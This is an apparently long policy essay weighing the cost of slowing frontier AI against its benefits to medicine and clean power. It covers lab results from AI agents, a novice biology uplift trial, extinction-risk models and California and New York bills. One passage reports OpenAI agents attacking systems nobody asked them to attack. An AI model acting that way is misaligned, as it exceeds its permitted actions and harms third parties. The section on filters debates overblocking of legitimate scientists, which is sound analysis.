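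The record in energy supports Aguirre's argument well. Almost all the grid and cooling software backed by good evidence is specialised, and only four of the 154 climate claims that Joshi examined involved general-purpose generative tools.

The record in medicine is harder to interpret because a drug takes about ten years to develop. Work on the drugs now reaching the FDA began before general models could do useful chemistry. Nimbus, for example, identified zasocitinib in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Specialised models would therefore dominate today's list of successes even if general models were about to overtake them.

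The potential loss also depends on which models the law restricts. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing frontier models in use and remove only the benefits that later systems might add, which is the loss that Castro of ITIF fears. The laboratory results of 2025 and 2026 all came from existing models, so they cannot show what superintelligence would add. They are better evidence of what patients might lose under a stricter law that kept today's general models away from scientists.

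### General models in the laboratory

Anthropic's staff have described Claude's role in science in different ways. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool praised AlphaFold but said that Anthropic's agents would instead take over slow analysis and coordination, while people would make the discoveries. Later that year, Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's sales to healthcare and life sciences, told an audience that Claude "can run the work", R&D World reported.

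Anthropic has tested something close to Jandali's claim in protein design. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target protein. Researchers gave the models a long prompt, scientific papers and access to powerful computers, then left them to work for one or two days at a time. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised design programs and picked the designs to send for testing. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and found that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, with at least one binding to each of 14 of the 15 targets.

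| Set-up | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per 24-hour session | 35.1% |
| Typical project, Anthropic's estimate | 10% to 15% |

The last row comes from a public database, not from teams given the same targets and computing time. Claude had a lot of computing time, up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips in each 48-hour session. A contest that Adaptyv Bio ran on one of the targets gives a closer comparison. On that target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound in the one-target set-up, compared with 3.7% of the contest entrants' designs, and its top-ranked design beat the winner's. But none of the 90 designs for another protein clearly bound.

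In this test, Claude ran publicly available specialised models that protein engineers already use, and did the job of the expert who normally spends days or weeks choosing methods and sorting the output. The expert could still do the work without Claude, but more slowly. Anthropic points out that minibinders are not a standard kind of drug and that finding a good binder is just a first step, so Claude saves weeks in a process that takes about ten years. A small laboratory without such an expert might gain more, because it could try projects it would otherwise have to skip.

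This work may also not need the most capable model available. Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, designed proteins that bound TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, while Mythos Preview failed. A result from one target is weak evidence, and Anthropic doesn't know why the weaker model did better. But if the previous model were nearly as useful to drug designers, a law that delayed the newest one would slow their work less.

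Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 on routine chemistry, giving it the raw instrument files for one sample from a contract laboratory and a two-sentence request. The model returned finished results in under 25 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report took four days, but much of that was probably waiting. According to its records, hands-on processing took about two minutes for one of the two kinds of test.

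Other teams have had AI agents plan research that people then checked in the laboratory. James Zou's agents at Stanford University designed dozens of small antibodies against variants of the Covid-19 virus for laboratory testing, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*. The agents used specialised tools, including AlphaFold. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites further systems whose drug candidates, gene-editing experiments and biological hypotheses held up in laboratory tests.

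Adaptyv Bio, which sells such tests, expects research to combine general models that plan, specialised models that design or predict, and automated laboratories that measure the results. If that is right, society could restrict the general models and keep the specialised ones, but it would have to pay people to do the planning.

### The search that found a CRISPR-like system

The most ambitious example comes from basic biology. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is next to a long run of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the gene-editing technique.

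*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed its work, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found the CRISPR-like system during a side investigation, while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

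Yoon and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, use this to argue for general models. The usual software for searching such databases sorts results by features chosen in advance, so it misses anomalies that nobody thought to look for. A biologist reading the DNA can notice them but cannot read billions of sequences. A general model can in principle do both. Once somebody knows about the repeats, though, a simple program can find more of them, so the general model's advantage is in the initial discovery.

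The finding is far from leading to a medicine. Anthropic's scientists showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

Other biologists were less impressed. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The article itself took a middle position, describing the cut from 200,000 candidates to a few as real scientific work, and as notable because a general-purpose chatbot did it.

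Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who worked on the same enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had made the discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) describes the dispute. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team knew about the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published. The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it, so Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

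Anthropic's accounts differ on how much people guided the work. According to the announcement, the company's scientists supplied only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says the search ran without human help, but that the authors then "directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

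No public evidence settles who directed which parts of the work, but credit matters less for AI law than for the people involved. If Anthropic's account is right, a general model independently found in a day something that specialists also considered worth years of study, which is good evidence of its ability. The Copenhagen team's work is equally good evidence that biologists could find the system without an autonomous search, although Claude helped them with code. The marginal benefit of the 949 sessions may therefore be earlier publication. The benefit could be much larger for systems that no biologist has noticed yet, but nobody can count those.

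### Is a research agent a tool?

Aguirre's proposal depends on distinguishing tools from the systems he wants to stop, and research agents make this difficult. The enzyme search used a general-purpose model that ran for most of a day without anyone directing it, so the system has two of the three properties that Aguirre would not allow together. It probably lacks the third, since biologists say they can do the same work themselves. His proposal could therefore allow the system, even though it is not a purpose-built tool.

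People could make such an agent more like a tool by giving it only biological databases and design programs and having a scientist approve each stage. In the protein test, Anthropic expected that experts who guided Claude would get even better results than it got alone. If so, closer human control might do little harm to the results of this kind of work, and could even improve them, but it would save experts less time.

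Whether these benefits can be separated from general models depends on the use. A utility can get better wind forecasts without general models, and a chemist can predict a protein's shape with AlphaFold, a specialized model. But scientists increasingly use general models for the planning, coding and reading that surround those tools, and a law that took today's general models away from them would slow that work. A ban on superintelligence would not slow it, and neither would a law like SB 53, which mainly requires safety plans and reports.

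### The same knowledge for cures and weapons

Preventing AI's dangers without losing its cures is harder if both come from the same abilities. Alex Bores described this dual-use problem when he said that AI's pathways to cures are also pathways to biological weapons. TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports his remark alongside a warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of helping a novice create a known biological threat.

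Protein design is a clear case of the overlap. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic advertised Claude's success at protein design but also explained that it had blocked this and other dual-use biology for ordinary users of Claude Fable 5, because it thought criminals might use the same skill for dangerous research. The overlap is smaller for tasks such as measuring a sample's purity, which helps almost any chemist but is hardly the step that holds back a would-be attacker.

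Dual use also weakens a simple argument for specialised tools. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses can be as dangerous as a general one when an expert uses it, which is why Inglesby wanted the developers of such models to test them too. General models are a particular worry because they can explain things to someone with no training, so the main public argument about them concerns novices.

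In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores defends the act, which combines published safety plans with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. He argues that without such rules, competition pushes companies to cut testing from six months to three, then to two. To the objection that rules drive innovation away, he replies that New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and Wall Street stayed.

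The comparison works well for the duties to plan and report, which resemble the cybersecurity rules, but less well for the ban on release, because few banks had to withhold a main product over a security rule. How much the ban would delay new medicines depends on how often models fail their tests and whether developers could still let selected scientists use a model that failed.

### What AI did for 153 novices

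The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial run from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than the help a member of the public could get from them.

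The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus, and they used a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when the researchers planned the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
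| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it succeeded, while almost everybody else failed. Forecasters had expected both the novices and the models to do far better. Hong and colleagues connect this with a gap between written tests and real laboratories. AI models beat experts on many biology questions, but a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

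This does not show that AI made no difference, because with so few successes the data fit anything from a 76% fall in the chance of finishing to a rise of more than two and a half times. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also smaller signs that AI helped, as the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

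The set-up could have understated the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person might learn to use the models better. The set-up could also have overstated the danger, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to join the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used as an estimate of the worst case.

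The trial's larger limitation is its age. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which developers have since replaced several times. Agents in 2026 run long projects and design proteins that bind to their targets, which users could not rely on the older models to do. The trial is a good reason to distrust predictions based on written tests alone, but it gives little assurance about current models.

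If a chatbot that does very well in biology exams barely helps a beginner in the lab, then exam scores are also weak evidence that it will speed up medical research. Trained scientists can spot a bad suggestion and use a good one, so they may be the people most able to benefit from general models, whereas many of the people safety rules aim to stop lack that training.

Developers' own assessments have become more cautious since the trial. Anthropic has two risk thresholds in this field, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests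 would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Treating a model as past a threshold may partly be a precaution, so it is a different kind of evidence from a trial in which people succeed or fail.

### When a filter stops a scientist

Developers reduce the risk mainly with filters, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and stop exchanges that look dangerous. But someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may ask about the same virus in much the same words, so a filter based only on the conversation cannot always tell them apart.

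Dangerous requests are presumably rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 innocent ones. The wrongful blocks would also affect some people more than others, such as a virologist who might meet the filter every day when a student revising for an exam might never notice it.

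These numbers are only an illustration, because the true rate is unknown. Anthropic's post does not give it, and no developer seems to have published how often its filters stop legitimate biologists. Without that figure, nobody can say how much the filters slow research, so claims that they are crippling or harmless are guesses. A developer could measure the rate fairly cheaply by asking working biologists to submit a sample of their ordinary questions.

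Some work has no rate to measure because the developer has blocked a whole subject. In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking life science research in its most capable public model. Scientists could still use Opus 5, which handled the chemistry files well. They lost whatever advantage the more capable model had over Opus 5, and the results on TNFα suggest that for a particular target this advantage can be small, or that Opus 5 can even do better.

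The usual proposal for reducing the loss is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a researcher is, where they work and what they want to do, and then relaxes the filters for that person. The developer can keep records and withdraw the permission if something looks wrong. Anthropic said in August that an access programme for scientists was one of its highest priorities, but it had not yet launched one. Its own biologists already had similar access, since they used Mythos 5 for the enzyme search.

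In principle, such a scheme can allow work on cures and block work on weapons better than a division between general and specialised models can, because it restricts who uses a model rather than what the model can do. A company with ten vetted chemists could use a frontier model that the public can't, so a law that restricted general release would affect it little. The scheme would not stop a vetted person with bad intentions, or a thief with a vetted person's password. It would also favour large companies and famous universities, whose staff are easy to check. A two-person startup or a scientist in a poor country might wait much longer for approval, or never apply.

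Researchers would also have to trust the developer, because they may need to describe unpublished work to get permission. Anthropic, for example, runs its own biology laboratory. Mestre has stopped using Claude, despite Anthropic's assurance that it did not train on his conversations. If many scientists felt the same way, vetted access would protect fewer of the benefits than intended, however well the filters worked.

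## How much would slower AI development cost in lives and clean power?

A filter that blocks a virologist's question delays one scientist's work, but a law that slows AI itself could lead to deaths if AI would otherwise have produced new medicines sooner. The cost of delay is the good lost because a benefit arrives later. Opponents of AI regulation often mention it but seldom calculate it.

### The argument at its strongest

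Marc Andreessen, one of the main donors to Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". In reply, Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

The argument has some force. A death caused by a drug arriving too late is as real as one caused by a bad drug, but legislators can easily overlook it because nobody knows who the patient was. Andreessen gave no numbers, though, and "any deceleration" could mean a two-week delay for testing or a permanent ban.

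The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a world without superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will.

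If the average person has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people who survived its launch could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it would raise average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

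Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. If p is the risk of extinction from launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁.

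| Risk of extinction from launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours launching at once, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or value their first extra decades more than later ones. These changes lengthen some waits, but most remain short.

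Bostrom's formula assumes a yearly death risk, m₀, of 1/40 (2.5%), which gives an average of 40 more years of life. Among eight billion people, that risk also implies 200 million deaths a year. The true number is about 62 million, because most people are young and the risk comes later in life, so the formula overstates the loss of life from a short wait about threefold. For a 20% risk from AI that falls by 10% a year, lowering m₀ to 1% raises the best wait from eight months to almost nine years.

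The argument also depends on death rates falling as soon as superintelligence arrives. Bostrom expects AI just below that level to save lives more slowly, because new treatments need long trials. He adds that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced an effective anti-ageing treatment first, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence.

Bostrom considers only people alive today, leaves future generations for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any policy. He advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, when researchers can study the real system. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

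### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), running an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g, but has a probability δ of ending humanity. People should keep running it as long as

δ × v < g

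where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year.

In Jones's example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption, so people should go ahead with AI, but a 2% risk costs 12%, so they should stop immediately. Jones calls these risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

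As people get richer, v rises, and eventually the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, people should run the AI for 40 years, growing 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

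The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer. In a second version of the model, people decide once whether to adopt AI and face all the risk at that moment. AI again raises growth to 10% a year, and in one case it also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%.

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
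| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra money matters less as people get richer. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Extra years of life don't lose value this way, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive. The promise of cures is therefore a much stronger reason to accept risk than the promise of wealth.

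But the 29% depends on AI raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, far more than medicine has achieved with AI so far. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would disagree.

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and later found an error in the code that chose the length of the pause. The corrected code selects a pause in some cases where the original did not.

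### A simple break-even

Whether to have AI at all is a bigger question than most legislators face. For a law that only slows AI, a simpler calculation will do. Suppose AI would prevent L deaths a year and the law delays this by d years, so that the delay costs L × d lives. If the law also lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves an average of Δp × N lives, where N is the number of people alive. On that count, the delay is worth it if

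Δp > L × d / N

If each year of delay leads to 30 million deaths, a half-year delay leads to 15 million. To save as many lives on average in a population of eight billion, the law would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points, for example from 5% to just over 4.8%. The table shows how the required reduction changes with L and d.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Half a year's delay | One year | Ten years |
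|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.38 points | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| 30 million | 0.19 points | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 million | 0.02 points | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 300,000 | 0.002 points | 0.004 points | 0.04 points |

Thirty million is about half of all deaths, the same proportion as in Jones's example. The figure fits Dario Amodei's hopes for biology, but it is far above the number of deaths that AI-discovered drugs prevent today, since the FDA has not approved any. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential instead of arguing for it.

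Views about the danger matter as much as views about medicine. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 20%, a fall of 0.19 percentage points would remove about a hundredth of the danger, but at 1% it would remove almost a fifth. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could never justify the half-year delay by the lives it would save, because even removing the whole danger would save too few.

For a smaller disaster, the same delay would have to reduce the risk by much more. If the danger is a pandemic that would kill 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, the delay would have to make it 19 percentage points less likely.

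A delay could even increase the danger. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI work to less careful countries or into military programmes. Londoño argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people who defend computer systems.

Counting deaths is also crude, because it treats a 90-year-old and a child equally. If the typical patient saved by AI would gain ten years, and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, counting years of life instead cuts the required fall from 0.19 points to about 0.05. If AI would give everyone another 1,400 years, the two losses would be about equal and the figure would stay at 0.19.

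### Late benefits and future generations

Even if AI eventually prevents 30 million deaths a year, it will not do so at first. If the number grows gradually, a delay postpones each increase, and the additional deaths by any date are roughly the length of the delay in years times the yearly number of deaths that AI would have been preventing by then. If AI would be preventing three million deaths a year a decade from now, a half-year delay would lead to about 1.5 million additional deaths over that decade. The rest of the loss would come later, by which time other research might have found some of the same cures.

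A delay to AI may also delay medicine by less time, because drugs are often held up by trials rather than by a lack of better models. If a half-year delay to AI delayed medicine by only one month, the required fall would be 0.03 points instead of 0.19.

The required fall in extinction risk is also smaller if future generations count, because extinction would prevent their lives too. If 100 million people would be born each year for the next thousand years, extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives and end eight billion present ones, so the required fall would be 0.014 points. Someone who thinks only existing people count would keep the original figure.

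Jones seems to find the opposite. When he puts more weight on the future in the version of his model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change death rates, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. His result differs because people in his model adopt AI now or never, so turning it down shortens the lives of every later generation. After a short delay, later generations would still live longer, so including them strengthens the case for waiting if waiting makes extinction less likely.

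### A year's delay in cutting emissions

The same method gives a rough estimate of how a delay would affect emissions. If AI's emissions savings would otherwise grow steadily to the IEA's full potential of 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, starting a year late would add a total of 1,400 million tonnes to emissions by the end of 2035. If adoption reached only a quarter of that potential, the delay would add 350 million tonnes.

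A delay to all of AI would probably slow the building of data centres too. If data centre emissions also ran a year behind their expected path, the world would avoid about 170 million tonnes over the same period. The net loss would then be 1,230 million tonnes at full adoption, but only 180 million at a quarter of full adoption. The 170 million figure overstates the offset, because data centres do much besides AI.

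Governments can make up for lost emissions savings by cutting more elsewhere later, though at a cost, but nobody can make up for a patient's death. A law on frontier models would not affect most of the emissions savings, because they come mainly from specialised models.

### What a law would really delay

The calculation so far assumes a halt to all of AI's benefits, but most laws affect only a small part of them. For a given law, L should include only the deaths that AI would prevent through work that the law delays. If those deaths are 5% of the 30 million, the required fall for a half-year delay is less than 0.01 points.

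The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China over a long slowdown. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says it would take "many years" to make the risk very small. If that means ten years, and preventing all 30 million deaths a year depended on the research, the slowdown would lead to 300 million deaths. It would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 3.8 percentage points. That may seem a small reduction to someone who thinks the danger is high, but if that person were wrong, the loss of life would be enormous.

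Anthropic's recent delay is much smaller. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to protect its files from theft. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that six weeks is "very substantial" in so close a race. One reader of the post wondered whether the delay was simply a natural gap between training runs.

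Lifland's group estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both lengths through the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures depend on that group's assumptions. The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to one model after another.

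The table shows how many lives would be lost if each measure delayed all of AI's medical benefits, assumed to save 30 million lives a year, by as long as it delayed AI development.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Lives lost | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 160,000 to 250,000 | 0.002 to 0.003 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 3 million | 0.04 points |
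| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 10 million | 0.13 points |

A realistic estimate of the lives lost could be close to zero, because these are delays to dangerous capabilities or superintelligence, and medical research can continue without either. During the six weeks, drug researchers can keep using Anthropic's existing models, other companies' models and their own specialised software. The loss looks large, even for a delay of a few days, when AI is assumed to prevent half of all deaths.

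A delay this short adds little safety by itself, so its value depends on what the company does with the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns that September were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Could an accident delay the benefits for longer?

Some people who want AI's benefits quickly also support slowing down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants AI companies to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock doubt that his proposals would gain that much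 time.

Caution could also bring cures sooner if it prevented an accident that led to much harsher rules. Suppose such rules would hold AI back for D years, and a precaution that costs d years makes them less likely by q. The precaution saves time on average if

q × D > d

If harsh rules would last five years, a three-day precaution has to make them 0.16 percentage points less likely to prevent as much expected delay as it causes. A half-year precaution has to make them ten points less likely. If the precaution and the rules would delay the same benefits, this calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many lives AI would save or of the chance of extinction.

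Nuclear power is the usual example of such a backlash. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American regulators added safety requirements that made new plants slower and more expensive to build. But utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline.

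The evidence from Fukushima is stronger. After the 2011 accident, Japan closed all its reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and none restarted under new rules until 2015. Germany reversed its recent decision to keep its reactors open longer, shut eight almost at once and closed the last three in 2023. Germany lost clean power because of an accident in another country, even though its own reactors had not failed.

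Gene therapy is a medical example of development slowed by safety concerns. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him a virus carrying a working copy of a gene. The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and in 2003 it paused others after children in a French trial developed leukaemia. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Researchers spent much of that time finding safer ways to deliver genes, which they would have needed anyway.

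The FDA also found that the Pennsylvania researchers had broken their trial's rules, including by treating Gelsinger when his blood ammonia was too high. Following the existing rules might have prevented his death. This supports careful precautions, but not slowing a whole field.

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. Senator Sanders cited the attacks and other incidents when he called for a pause, and Amodei gave the attacks as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. Londoño instead concluded that companies should improve their test environments and continue development.

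The incident shows that an accident can increase demands for strict rules, but it doesn't show that legislators will pass them. Those rules might also leave most medical research unaffected, in which case the backlash would cause fewer deaths than the simple comparison suggests. But Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good.

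## What do bills say about AI's benefits, and what do they do about them?

Legislators almost never calculate how much would be lost through delay. When a bill mentions AI's benefits, it usually does so in the findings, so readers can learn whether a benefit mattered by comparing the findings with the duties that follow.

### One sentence in two California bills

SB 53's finding about medicine, wildfires and climate science comes almost word for word from an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024. The main change was replacing "generative artificial intelligence" with "foundation models". The duties changed far more. As introduced, SB 1047 required the largest developers to test models before release and meet cybersecurity standards (Gillmore, 2024, *Legislation Introduced in California to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*). The version that the legislature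 passed also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors claimed in the accompanying memorandum that AI is leading to life-changing medicines.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
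| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, on similar grounds | No, but a large developer must follow its own published safety framework |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | None | Planned |

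Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, even though small, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill could protect the public poorly while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". In his veto message, he defended innovation in general and did not mention medicine.

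SB 53 didn't fix the problem that Newsom described. It still selects models by size and doesn't address how people use them, but its duties are lighter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". It also lists changes that the bill's supporters made during 2025 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

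SB 53's other findings fit this narrower law. In one, the legislature calls for policy to "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". In another, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the law's revenue and computing tests do this in practice. But in a later finding it warns that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need more legislation. A future senator could cite these findings in support of either a lighter law or a stricter one.

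The part of SB 53 closest to a promise of benefits is CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Of the five things the California Governor's Office said the law does, the cluster was the only one listed under innovation. For CalCompute, the law requires only a plan, which a consortium of 14 unpaid members must write by 1 January 2027 before dissolving. Even that requirement takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The plan must recommend a process for choosing which users and projects get computing time, but no clause reserves time for medicine or climate science.

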